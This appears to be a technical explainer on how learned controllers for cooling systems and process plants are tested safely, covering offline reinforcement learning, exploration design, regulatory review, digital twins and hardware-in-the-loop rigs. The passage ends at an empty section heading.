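# Testing learned controllers in working industrial facilities, and what long operation shows about their safety

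## What is a learned controller, and where does it sit in a working plant?

A learned controller is a program that runs physical equipment by a rule its developers fitted to data or found by trial in simulation. An ordinary controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote by hand. The equipment may be a chemical reactor, a distillation column, the chillers of a large building or the cooling of a data centre. The motive is often to save energy. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that cooling accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of a typical data centre's energy consumption. To reduce this, the researchers connected a learned controller to the cooling units of a commercial data centre in China. Such a program eventually has to run in a live facility, one that is serving customers or making product during the trial.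 How much harm its mistakes can do there depends on which equipment it can control and on the other controls and protections around it.

### A cooling unit and its feedback loop

In a server room cooling unit, a fan blows warm room air across a coil of cold water and into the "cold aisle" in front of the servers. The unit has two adjustable settings: the fan speed, which sets how much air moves, and the water valve opening, which sets how much cold water reaches the coil. The unit has to hold the air at, say, 23 °C while the servers' heat output rises and falls.

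The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic arrangement. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a setpoint (the target value, here 23 °C) and computes a command, and an actuator such as a valve motor carries out the command. The air temperature changes, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats. The loop is closed because the controller's output affects its next input. In an open loop, the valve would stay at a fixed setting whatever the thermometer showed.

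The simplest control rule is a thermostat's, which turns cooling fully on above one temperature and off below another. A review of heating and cooling control, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), cites design guidance that on/off control makes a room's temperature swing by at least 1.1 °C. Bringing the two temperatures closer together narrows the swing, but the equipment then switches more often and wears out sooner.

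A smoother rule opens the valve in proportion to the error, which is the measured temperature minus the setpoint. This leaves a permanent offset, because the valve stays further open only while some error remains. If a disturbance would shift the temperature by Δ without control, the remaining error is Δ/(1 + *KK*ₚ), where *K* is how strongly the room responds to the valve and *K*ₚ is how strongly the controller responds to the error. If Δ is 3 °C and *KK*ₚ is 8, the remaining error is a third of a degree. A larger *K*ₚ shrinks the offset but makes the loop more likely to oscillate.

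PID control, the standard hand-tuned rule in industry, deals with this by adding two terms:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

Here *u* is the valve command and *e* is the error. The integral (the I) keeps growing while any error persists, which removes the offset. The derivative (the D) responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. The constants *K*ᵢ and *K*_d set the weights of these two terms. Building engineers usually leave out the derivative because rooms respond slowly and it complicates tuning.

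PID controllers can fail in known ways. If a unit is off overnight but its control loop keeps running, the integral term accumulates error that the equipment cannot correct. In a simulation of a heated room by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, eight hours of accumulated error held the valve fully open after the morning restart, and the room overshot its target temperature by more than 6 °C. Operators can easily avoid this by disabling the controller while the plant is off.

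A PID loop also handles one measurement and one actuator, while a server room may have eleven units whose air mixes. Model predictive control (MPC) can control them together. At each step, the program uses a model and the latest readings to predict the temperatures that would follow from possible sequences of fan and valve moves, then picks the cheapest sequence that stays within the limits. It applies only the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh readings. The results depend on the model, which somebody has to build, check and keep up to date for each building. The model can also be learned from data, so the border between MPC and learned control is blurred. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a large data centre where the controller learned a linear model of the cooling through random but safe trial moves, then used MPC to set fan speeds and water flow.

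### The layers of a plant's control

Local loops like the one above are the bottom layer. A large plant has hundreds of them, and NIST puts their cycle times between milliseconds and minutes.

A higher-level computer system connects the local controllers. In a refinery or chemical plant this is the distributed control system (DCS), and in a building it is the building management system (BMS). It collects readings, keeps records and sends setpoints to the local controllers.

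The next layer determines the setpoints. In continuous chemical processes, an optimisation program typically waits for the plant to settle, computes the cheapest operating point that meets the constraints, and passes it to the PID loops as a setpoint, according to *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Many chiller plants use a simpler set of hand-written rules, called the Sequence of Operations, which determines when each machine starts and what target it gets.

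Operators watch all this on screens, respond to alarms, change setpoints and can switch equipment to manual control. Alarms depend on a person noticing and acting in time, whereas an interlock is a fixed rule that automatically stops or blocks equipment at a limit. In the simulated chemical plant of *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), the local loops act every 36 seconds, and interlocks halt the plant if the reactor passes 175 °C or a gauge pressure of 3,000 kPa.

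A plant where a failure could kill people may also have a safety instrumented system. This system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and is used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers often keep it independent of ordinary control so that a fault in one does not disable the other. This independence matters when they calculate how much each protective layer reduces the risk. According to NIST, these systems are typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. A server room is more likely to rely on interlocks, alarms and spare cooling capacity.

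### Where a learned controller attaches

A learned program could in principle write to almost any point in this stack. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four roles for it: adjusting the constants of an existing PID loop, replacing the loop and commanding the actuator directly, working with an MPC layer, or choosing the setpoints that the loops track.

Learned controllers in live facilities usually sit at the supervisory level. The standard example is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), in which a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane ran a learned controller on the chiller plants of two commercial facilities. Every five minutes, the controller issued twelve values, some of them setpoints and others on/off switches. The BMS checked these values for safety and could change them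 before they reached the machines. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), control returned to the Sequence of Operations when no available action was safe.

Zhan and colleagues' program replaced the cooling units' own PID controllers and directly set each unit's fan speed and valve opening, a total of 22 values for a room with eleven units. This matters for safety because a program that only writes setpoints leaves the PID loops running. They keep correcting disturbances between the program's decisions, and an engineer can limit the possible damage by restricting the range of setpoints. If the program writes valve positions instead, each valve stays where the program left it until the next decision, unless another layer intervenes.

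Cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, with CISA as the lead US agency, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and keeping the ability to return to conventional automation or manual operation. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

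### State, action, reward and policy

Most of the learned controllers discussed here are trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve a decision rule by scoring the results of its decisions. Its specialized terms are easy to apply to the cooling unit.

The state is the set of numbers on which a decision rests: air temperatures in the aisles, the temperature of the incoming water, the power the servers draw. Zhan and colleagues used about 80 such numbers for a server room. The action is what the controller sets. The reward is a score for each time step, higher when the step went well. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action, and it is the thing that training produces. Luo and colleagues set out the task in a form close to this:

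$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_{\min}\le a_t\le a_{\max}, \qquad c(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c})\le c_{\max}$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward *r* over the period up to *T*. Every action *a* must stay in its permitted range, and some function *c* of the coming states *s*, such as the highest temperature up to time *T*_c, must stay under its limit. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward one hour ahead counts for 89 per cent as much as an immediate one.

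A program can always keep its own commands in range, because it chooses them. But it has to predict whether the air will stay under 25 °C, so that guarantee is only as good as the model making the prediction. Luo and colleagues' program discarded every action that the model predicted would break a limit, with a margin for the model's uncertainty, and chose among the rest.

Another approach puts the limit into the reward. In the server-room study, the reward falls with the cube of fan speed, because fan power rises with that cube (a fan slowed by a fifth draws about half the power). The reward also falls by a weighted penalty, ln(1 + exp(*T* − ρ)), for each cold-aisle sensor, where *T* is the reading and ρ is the threshold. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold, and 2.13 at two degrees above it. The penalty rises smoothly and sets no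 hard limit, so if the weights are badly chosen, the policy with the best score can be one that saves fan power by letting the room run hot.

The expectation sign also needs care because it denotes an average over weather, load and chance. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that the usual constrained version of reinforcement learning also satisfies its limits only on average, which they consider typically insufficient for engineering systems. They instead require the state to lie in the permitted region with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. The learning method may not provide any proof either. In the survey table in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), methods that learn a model with bounded error can support guarantees that the system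 respects its constraints, but the entry for reinforcement learning without a model is "none intrinsic".

### Learning on the equipment, in a simulator, or from records

A policy needs experience to learn from. In online learning, the program tries actions on the real equipment and adjusts to the results, so some early actions will be poor. Training in a simulator keeps those poor actions off the equipment, and most research on buildings works this way, but the policy then fits the simulator, including its errors. Offline reinforcement learning trains only on stored operating records. Zhan and colleagues used it because they judged an accurate simulator of a server room too costly to build. The methods can also be used in sequence. Luo and colleagues first trained on less than a year of records from the old controller, then retrained every day on new data from the plant under the new one,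 which included some deliberately exploratory actions.

Learning from records has a particular weakness. Many methods estimate a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. In the common method called Q-learning, training moves each estimate towards a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action *a*′ in the next state *s*′. Suppose the old controller always ran the fan between 60 and 80 per cent. The records then contain nothing about 20 per cent, but the neural network that stores *Q* returns a number for it all the same. That number is an extrapolation. It may be too low or too high, and the maximum picks out the ones that are too high. With ten untried actions of equal true value and independent, normally distributed errors, the largest estimate exceeds the truth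 by about one and a half standard deviations on average. The inflated figure goes into the target for the preceding state, then into the one before that, and so spreads.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), named this problem extrapolation error and showed that the estimates can be arbitrarily bad where data are missing. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains that an online learner can correct an overestimate by taking the action and getting a worse result than it predicted. A learner that has only stored records cannot make that correction. The errors also favor extreme actions. In the benchmark datasets of *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), recorded actions averaged 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible size, while the actions with the highest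 estimated value were almost always at the edge of the permitted range. In a cooling unit, that could mean running a fan at its minimum speed on a hot afternoon.

Most offline methods therefore hold the policy near what the records contain. Zhan and colleagues, for example, penalise the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. However, a policy tied closely to the old controller's behaviour cannot improve much on it. Records with little variation in the actions can also produce a model that doesn't take the actions into account. Luo and colleagues found that many of the old controller's settings had never changed, and their model often predicted from the state alone. It scored well on the records but was little use for choosing between actions.

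### Shadow mode, advisory mode and closed loop

A trained policy can be connected to a facility in several ways, and a claim that it "ran for six months" means little unless the reader knows which one was used. In shadow mode, the policy receives live readings and computes actions, which are only logged. The old controller still runs the equipment, so the log cannot show how the facility would have responded to those actions. In advisory mode, the policy recommends a setpoint, and an operator decides whether to enter it. In closed loop, the policy's outputs go to the equipment and change the readings it receives next. This is the only mode in which its own errors feed back into its inputs. CISA advises caution with such active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

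### What a limit protects

Trial reports commonly include constraint violations. A violation occurs when a measured quantity goes outside its set limit, whether or not harm follows. How serious a violation is depends on what the limit is for.

Some limits protect the product or service. A distillation column has to deliver a certain purity, and the cold aisles of the data centre in China were meant to stay below 25 °C. Breaching such a limit may spoil a batch or break a contract. Equipment limits, such as a minimum water flow through a chiller, prevent damage that may take months to repair. Other limits protect people, and these also vary in urgency. In a building mentioned by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, carbon dioxide briefly reached 1,046 parts per million under an ordinary rule-based controller, above the Danish workplace threshold of 1,000. That violation was hardly an accident,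 whereas a reactor above its pressure limit could be minutes from one.

The chiller trials had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements. The action constraints always had to hold, but the facilities tolerated small breaches of the measurement constraints. The old rule-based controller also broke some of these, partly because people had set them too tight. "No violations" in a server room refers to air temperature and the servers' health, so it is not evidence that the same method could be trusted with the pressure in a reactor.

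## Why can developers not experiment freely in a live facility?

A learning program can make any number of mistakes in a simulator without causing harm. For *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained two algorithms on simulated tasks such as making a robot walk, repeating each run with five random seeds. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes, which would take about 82 years at a plant if each episode were one day.

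Simulators like these also leave out much of what makes a plant hard to control. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine difficulties. Real systems supply little data, often respond after unknown delays, have many variables to read and set, and have limits that a controller should rarely or never break. Sensors capture only part of the system's condition, and the goal usually combines several aims that nobody has weighed precisely. A controller may have to compute its actions very quickly, its developers may have only fixed logs to train on, and operators want to understand its decisions. When the researchers combined mild versions of several of these difficulties in simulation, both algorithms they tested soon failed. Algorithms have improved since 2020, but Schoellig and colleagues, writing in 2026, still warn that purely data-driven models may need more data than developers can practically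 collect on a real system.

### What a trial action can cost

In a chemical plant, the usual harm from experimenting is spoiled product. To learn how a reactor responds, engineers traditionally take it out of automatic control, step an input such as a valve to a new position and record what follows. Kuntz, Downs and colleagues (2023) explain in *An industrial case study on the combined identification and offset-free control* that this is expensive because the process has to leave its best operating point, and product quality is difficult or impossible to maintain while automatic control is off. Such tests account for most of the cost of installing model predictive control. A learning program that explored at random would disturb the process in the same way, probably for longer.

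A controller can damage equipment without causing any visible event. Repeated large control changes wear out valves and fans, and Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, point out that engineers usually do not measure the wear on a motor or the build-up in a pipe. A reward computed from energy and temperature omits this wear, so a policy can score well while shortening the life of a pump. In a data centre, a poor action warms the servers, which may slow down or fail, and the operator may owe customers compensation under a service contract.

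Some learning methods break limits during training and stay within them afterwards. This is acceptable in a simulator, but according to Bloor and colleagues, the limits in process plants typically have to hold during training too.

### One plant, in real time

Researchers often speed up learning by running hundreds of simulated copies of a system at once. A facility usually has one plant and no spare for training, so every exploratory action happens in production. The plant also can't be made to run faster. A controller that acts every five minutes, as in the chiller trials by Luo and colleagues, makes about 105,000 decisions a year, and some industrial systems take an hour or more per step.

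Developers cannot test two controllers under identical conditions in a live facility, because the weather, server load or feedstock changes between tests. When Kuntz and colleagues compared an old and a new model for controlling a reactor at Eastman Chemical's plant in Kingsport, Tennessee, they ran each model on a different day. The average tracking cost, which mostly measured how far the temperature strayed from its setpoint, was 38 per cent lower with the new model. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the old model had already failed to reach some temperature setpoints in an earlier test. But disturbances from upstream equipment can differ from day to day, and one pair of days is not enough to determine how much they contributed.

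The plant also changes over time. Pumps lose efficiency and pipes foul, so a controller tested in October runs slightly different equipment from one tested in March.

### Permission and formal review

Owners respond to these risks by restricting access. They may allow a trial on only some cooling units, during hours when engineers are on site, and within a narrow range of setpoints. Zhan and colleagues worked under such restrictions and moved part of their comparison to a testbed. Access also tends to depend on how well the first policy performs. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that owners usually expect a minimum level of performance, so a method that starts badly may be rejected before it can improve.

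At plants where a mistake could release toxic or explosive material, the law adds a formal step, management of change. In the United States, the process safety standard of OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, applies to processes with highly hazardous chemicals. Paragraph (l) of the standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires the employer to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. Before any change, the employer has to settle five points:

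- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- what has to change in the operating procedures
- the time period the change needs
- who has to authorise it

The employer must also inform and train the affected staff before the changed part of the process starts up.

A trial of a learned controller would fall under this rule on several grounds, because OSHA's guidance on the standard lists experimentation, computer program revisions and changes to alarms and interlocks among the changes that need review. Short trials are not exempt, since temporary changes "have caused a number of catastrophes over the years". The employer should set a time limit on temporary changes and check that everything goes back to its original condition afterwards. The review is internal, and a checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may call for a hazard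 evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

Under the guidance, operators can adjust the process within its established limits for pressure, temperature and flow, and need a review only to go outside them. This suggests that a program that chooses setpoints could be reviewed once, before installation, and then operate normally as long as it stays in the approved range. Retraining is harder to accommodate. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day, and at a plant under the OSHA standard each new version might count as a program revision. The employer would probably have to approve the retraining procedure in advance or keep the controller's policy fixed during the trial.

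US offshore oil and gas operators follow a similar rule, titled *What criteria for management of change must my SEMS program meet?* in the federal code (SEMS stands for safety and environmental management systems). They must review every change before they make it, including changes of personnel and contractors. Bringing in an outside team to run a controller could therefore require its own review. A server room cooled with air and water would normally fall outside both rules.

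### Why old records are a poor substitute

Most plants have years of stored records, and learning from them disturbs nothing. But where the old controller hardly varied its actions, a model can end up ignoring them, as Luo and colleagues found. A small example shows why. Suppose the temperature in a cold aisle follows

$$T = 23 + 0.1\,(L-70) - 0.1\,(u-70) + \varepsilon$$

where *L* is the server load and *u* the fan speed, both in per cent, and ε is a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Each extra point of load warms the air by a tenth of a degree, and each extra point of fan speed cools it by the same amount. In the records, the load varied with a standard deviation of 10 points. The old controller kept the fan near 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of half a point, and these small variations had nothing to do with the load.

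An analyst now fits the two coefficients to 100 independent readings. The standard error of the fan coefficient is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon}{s_u\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.5}{0.5\times\sqrt{100}} = 0.1$$

which is as large as the effect itself. The estimate could easily land anywhere between −0.3 and +0.1, so it may even have the wrong sign. The model predicts well all the same. Load alone explains 79.8 per cent of the variance in temperature, and adding the fan with its correct coefficient raises that to 80.0. On fresh records from the same controller, a model that ignores the fan would look just as good.

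The error matters when a program uses the model to choose an action. By the cube rule for fan power, a fan at 50 per cent speed draws about 36 per cent of the power it draws at 70 per cent. A model that ignores fan speed predicts 23 °C at either setting, so a program designed to save power chooses 50 per cent, and the real air settles at 25 °C.

If engineers instead vary the fan on purpose, with a standard deviation of 5 points, 100 readings reduce the standard error to 0.01. Reaching the same precision from the old records would take 10,000 readings. At one independent reading an hour, that is nearly fourteen months of ordinary operation, compared with about four days of deliberate testing.

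Feedback control makes it even harder to learn from operating records. Suppose each extra point of load warms the room by 0.1 °C, each extra point of fan speed cools it by 0.1 °C, and the old controller raises the fan by one point for every extra point of load. The two effects cancel, so the recorded temperature stays at 23 °C apart from noise. Because load and fan speed always move together, a regression can estimate only the sum of their coefficients, which is zero. The true coefficients, 0.1 and −0.1, fit the records no better than two zeros or the reverse pair, under which a faster fan heats the room. More data of this kind can't separate the two effects, so someone has to change the fan speed for a reason other than load.

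Logs also contain little information about safety limits. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect safety violations to be very rare in them, and operators often take a constraint for granted without writing it down.

Nor do records give a reliable score for a new policy before it runs. The basic method, importance sampling, reweights past results:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} G_m \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(u_t^m \mid x_t^m)}{\pi_\beta(u_t^m \mid x_t^m)}$$

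*G*ₘ is the total result of recorded episode *m*. The product measures how much more likely the new policy π was than the old one, π_β, to take the recorded actions *u* in the states *x*. Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers are deterministic. If the old controller always chose 70 per cent in some state and the new policy would choose 65, the fraction is zero and the episode contributes nothing. Developers can instead fit a model to the records and test the policy on that, but the estimate then has the same weakness as in the fan example. Owners want evidence of good performance before they grant access, and their existing records often cannot provide it.

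### How engineers make experiments tolerable

Engineers in system identification, the field of fitting models to plant data, have worked on this problem for decades. A test signal has to move the plant enough to reveal all of its dynamics, but it also has to be acceptable to the people running the plant. *"Plant-Friendly" System Identification* (Rivera, Lee and colleagues, 2003) uses "plant-friendly" for the broad goal of informative testing that meets the demands of industrial practice. *Multi-objective optimal input design for plant friendly identification* (Narasimhan and Rengaswamy) defines it through the limits that operators set on the length of the experiment, the amplitude of inputs and outputs, and the size of each move. These limits conflict with accuracy. In the fan example, halving the swings doubles the standard error, so the test has to run four times as long to reach the same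 accuracy.

The shape of the signal can recover some of the loss. A sum of sine waves tests several frequencies at once, but waves that peak together produce a spike. With eight equal waves in step, the peak is four times the signal's root-mean-square size. Shifting the waves so that they peak at different times fits the same energy into a narrower range. *Constrained Multisine Inputs for Plant-Friendly Identification of Chemical Processes* (Rivera, Braun and Mittelmann, 2002) describes how to design signals that keep the peak low relative to the root-mean-square size while meeting limits on the signal over time.

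Another approach is to leave the existing controller on and disturb its setpoint. At the Eastman reactor, Kuntz and colleagues applied eight setpoint pulses of about 30 minutes each, with 30 minutes between pulses for the process to settle. The test took about a working day, and the MPC program kept enforcing its constraints throughout. The method needs a working controller, so a new plant still requires some open-loop tests or a set of PID loops first.

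Engineers can also directly limit how much an experiment disturbs the output. In the simulations in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025), the user states how far the output may move, for example 10 per cent of the setpoint, and an algorithm designs a small probing signal to keep it within that limit. The algorithm first builds a rough model from 200 samples collected without probing. Keeping the output within the limit then depends on that model, which is least accurate at the start.

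Schoellig and colleagues describe safety filters that change a learned policy's exploratory actions only as much as necessary to keep the system within its limits. In their simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the policy with a filter kept the cart within its permitted stretch of track and learned from fewer trials than the policy without one. *Control-Oriented System Identification*, a 2025 survey, finds that researchers have given little attention to designing test signals for learned models, although these models often need far more data than classical ones.

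### Google's server-floor trial of 2018

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) directly tested how useful a few hours of exploration are. The trial used the data-centre controller mentioned earlier, which combined a learned linear model with MPC and was simple by current standards. It took place on a large Google server floor with many dozens of cooling units, and the model predicted temperatures and air pressures in 30-second steps.

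To gather data, the program moved every fan and valve in its own random walk:

$$u_{t+1} = \max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_t + v_t)\big), \qquad v_t \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta)$$

The researchers took the range from *u*_min to *u*_max from past operation. If there is no such history, they suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually. They limited each step to Δ because large jumps may wear out the hardware. A random walk suits both limits, since each move is small but the settings still move over the whole range. Exploration lasted three hours, or 360 steps.

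The team then trained three versions of the model. One used the three hours of random exploration. Another used a week of records from the existing PID controllers, 56 times as much data. The third used three hours in which the program always took the best action according to its current model, with no deliberate exploration. Each version ran the floor for about a day. The table gives the average cost of fan power and water, in arbitrary units, under four combinations of water temperature and server load.

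| Incoming water | Server load (share of maximum) | Random exploration, 3 hours | PID records, 1 week | Best-rated actions only, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 20.5 °C | up to 70% | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| above 20.5 °C | up to 70% | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| up to 20.5 °C | above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| above 20.5 °C | above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |

The model trained on three hours of exploration did better than the one trained on a week of records in every row of the table, by 3 to 11 per cent. Lazic and colleagues give an explanation that matches the fan example. The PID controllers held the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water, so a model could learn that offset and miss the effect of the fan and valve. The best-rated actions covered a wider range of settings than the PID records, but the model trained on them still had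 the highest cost.

The table also shows how easily a short trial can mislead. Going from light to heavy server load raised costs by roughly 60 to 80 per cent, far more than the choice of training data did. Before the researchers separated the conditions, the average costs for exploration and PID records were nearly equal, at 115.9 and 116.6. Their adjustment has weaknesses too, because it covers only the readings close to target, between 77 and 88 per cent of the data, and so leaves out the periods when a controller strayed.

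They also compared a day of MPC with a week of the old PID control. MPC was cheaper in three of the four conditions, by 31 per cent when the water was warm and the load heavy. PID was cheaper when the water was cool and the load light (95.3 against 106.4 for MPC). The researchers estimated that MPC could save about 9 per cent of the floor's cooling cost, but said a precise figure would need longer experiments.

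### Forty weeks for five controllers

Longer experiments use up plant time quickly. Suppose an owner wants to compare the existing controller with four others and runs each for two weeks in every season. With only one plant, the trials take 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 weeks. They fill ten weeks of each 13-week season, leaving three for changeovers, maintenance and lost days.

Even this schedule gives each controller only one fortnight per season. A heatwave in the second week of July would affect only the controller running at the time. A second round would reduce the effect of such chance events, but it would bring the total to 80 weeks. Seven controllers would need 14 weeks in a 13-week season. Training the same algorithm from different random seeds can produce different policies, which is why Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used five seeds in simulation. Testing five seeds of each of the four learned controllers,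 and the existing controller once, would take 168 weeks, more than three years.

The schedule also prevents developers from improving a controller during the trial. If they fix a fault they found in spring, the summer results belong to a different program, and the spring trial no longer counts towards the comparison. Tuning is also hard to fit into the schedule, even with methods that need very few trials. Schoellig and colleagues show one that finds a near-optimal value for a single controller setting in five attempts, each using 30 seconds of data from a balancing pole. At two weeks per attempt, the same search would take ten weeks of plant time, and the value it found might hold only for that season.

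## What can testbeds and simulators replace?

The 40-week comparison would take far less time in simulation. A digital twin is a simulation fitted to one facility and checked against its measurements, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory has one for its Frontier supercomputer. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024) reports that the twin replays a day of operation, including cooling, in about nine minutes. At that rate, 280 days of trials would take about 42 hours. Every controller would run under the same weather and server load, and a bad one could not overheat real equipment.

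Most research is tested only in simulation. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 control studies based on their abstracts. Eighteen had tested only in simulation, and five had tested on physical hardware or in a production facility.

### What is real in each substitute

A substitute for a real plant can reveal a fault only if it includes the fault's cause. The five main kinds of substitute differ in how much of the plant they include.

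| Substitute | What is real | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Only the control program | Programming errors, a badly weighted reward, poor behaviour in unusual weather | Anything the modeller left out or got wrong |
| Digital twin | The program, and the records used to fit the model | A policy that does not suit this plant's layout and usual loads | Model errors outside recorded operation, newly worn or broken parts |
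| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Control hardware, wiring and network, with a simulated plant | Late or lost messages, wrong units, slow computation | Errors in the simulated physics |
| Scaled physical testbed | Equipment, sensors and airflow, on a smaller scale | Sticking valves, noisy sensors, uneven cooling | Effects of size, number of units, age and staff |
| Spare or isolated unit | One unit of the facility itself | Quirks of that equipment and its connections | Interactions with other units, behaviour under the full load |

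A study's title may not make clear whether it used a physical testbed or a simulator. In *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) report that a learned controller used 22 per cent less power than the conventional controller built into EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator. Their "testbed" was a two-room data centre simulated in that software.

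A controller can be tested on a spare unit, but it is hard to give that unit realistic work without putting working equipment at risk. Frontier's cooling system has four parallel water loops, with three in use and one in reserve. Engineers could try a controller on the reserve loop's pump and heat exchanger, but the loop carries no heat until they connect it to working computers, and from then on a mistake can affect those computers.

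### Frontier's digital twin

Developers turn a simulator into a twin by adjusting its physical parameters until its output matches measurements. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) does this with records of the target building under its existing controller. Such records contain few unusual actions, as the fan example showed. A physics-based twin extrapolates better than a purely learned model, because conservation of energy still holds at fan speeds that nobody has tried, but its fitted parameters may be wrong at those speeds.

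The Frontier twin takes as input the heat from the 25 units that distribute coolant to the computer cabinets and the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, which limits how far evaporation can cool water. It then computes 317 pressures, flows, temperatures and other quantities every 15 seconds. The Oak Ridge team compared the cooling model with about 24 hours of measurements from 7 April 2024. The predicted ratio of total power to computing power came within 1.4 per cent of the measured one.

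That is a weaker test of the cooling model than it sounds. If the true ratio were 1.05, cooling would account for only 0.05 of it, and an error of 1.4 per cent in the whole ratio would be almost a third of the cooling power. The team also found that the simulated coolant supply temperature fluctuated more than the real one, and could not yet explain why. A policy trained on this model might learn to correct fluctuations that do not occur in the real plant.

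Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, checked a second twin of Frontier's cooling against a much longer record, 47,186 readings from a full year. Its typical error was below 2.7 per cent. They then used the twin to search for better pump flows and water temperatures. In the model, the best settings saved 30.1 per cent of the energy, or 27.8 per cent when they limited how fast the pumps and other actuators could change. They have not tried either version on the plant.

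Even a year of records leaves part of the model untested. Jadhav and Liu estimate that the plant pumps 2.9 times as much water as it needs to stay within its temperature limits. In winter it pumps about 200 kg per second. If the same ratio holds then, the minimum would be about 70 kg per second, well below the plant's usual range of 113 to 412 kg per second. A controller would save the most energy at flows near this minimum, where the model can't be checked against the records.

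### Learned controllers in the Frontier twin

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) turned the Oak Ridge twin into a training environment for learned controllers. It added simulated valves that divide the coolant among groups of servers in each cabinet. The controllers could set these valves, the coolant's temperature and flow, and the target temperature of the cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors. The 24-hour check in 2024 covered the original model but not these additions.

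This environment let the researchers add or remove parts of the control system one at a time to find out which mattered. Few operators would let a live data centre run with the weaker versions for such a test. The researchers began with five cabinets and two cooling towers. Hand-written rules kept the servers between 20 and 40 °C for 76.9 per cent of the time. A learned controller for coolant temperature and flow managed 64.9 per cent, and letting it control the valves as well raised this to 77.1 per cent. The final version also controlled the towers and used a neural network with a separate output for the valves. It kept the servers in range for 95.6 per cent of the time and used 13 per cent less tower power than the rules.

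The final version still let the servers go out of range for about an hour a day. It also performed worse in some layouts that were not in its training. With 15 cabinets and two towers, it kept the servers in range 86.2 per cent of the time and used 2 per cent more tower power than rule-based control. With 25 cabinets and four towers, it kept them in range 92.6 per cent of the time and used 20 per cent less tower power. All these results come from simulation, and Naug and colleagues plan to use a small physical cooling rig before any live facility.

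### Real hardware, simulated plant

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects physical equipment to a simulation that runs in real time. *Advanced Testing Chain Supporting the Validation of Smart Grid Systems and Technologies* (2018) distinguishes two forms. In one, a control board exchanges low-level signals with a simulated plant. In the other, the simulation drives real power equipment through an amplifier. The testbed in *Development of a hardware-In-the-Loop (HIL) testbed for cyber-physical security in smart buildings* (2022) uses the first form, with real building controllers sending voltage signals to a simulated office floor and its chiller plant. A setup like this can expose a reversed signal or a late command before either reaches a machine.

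Chen, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Hardware-in-the-loop Testbed for Laboratory Performance Verification*, connected real heating and cooling equipment to a simulated building with simulated occupants. Researchers can then observe how the real machines behave under any weather or occupancy they choose. But they had to keep delays in the connection short and prevent "hunting", in which the simulated and physical sides keep overcorrecting for each other. A controller that oscillates on such a rig may therefore work well in a real building.

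### The tropical testbed

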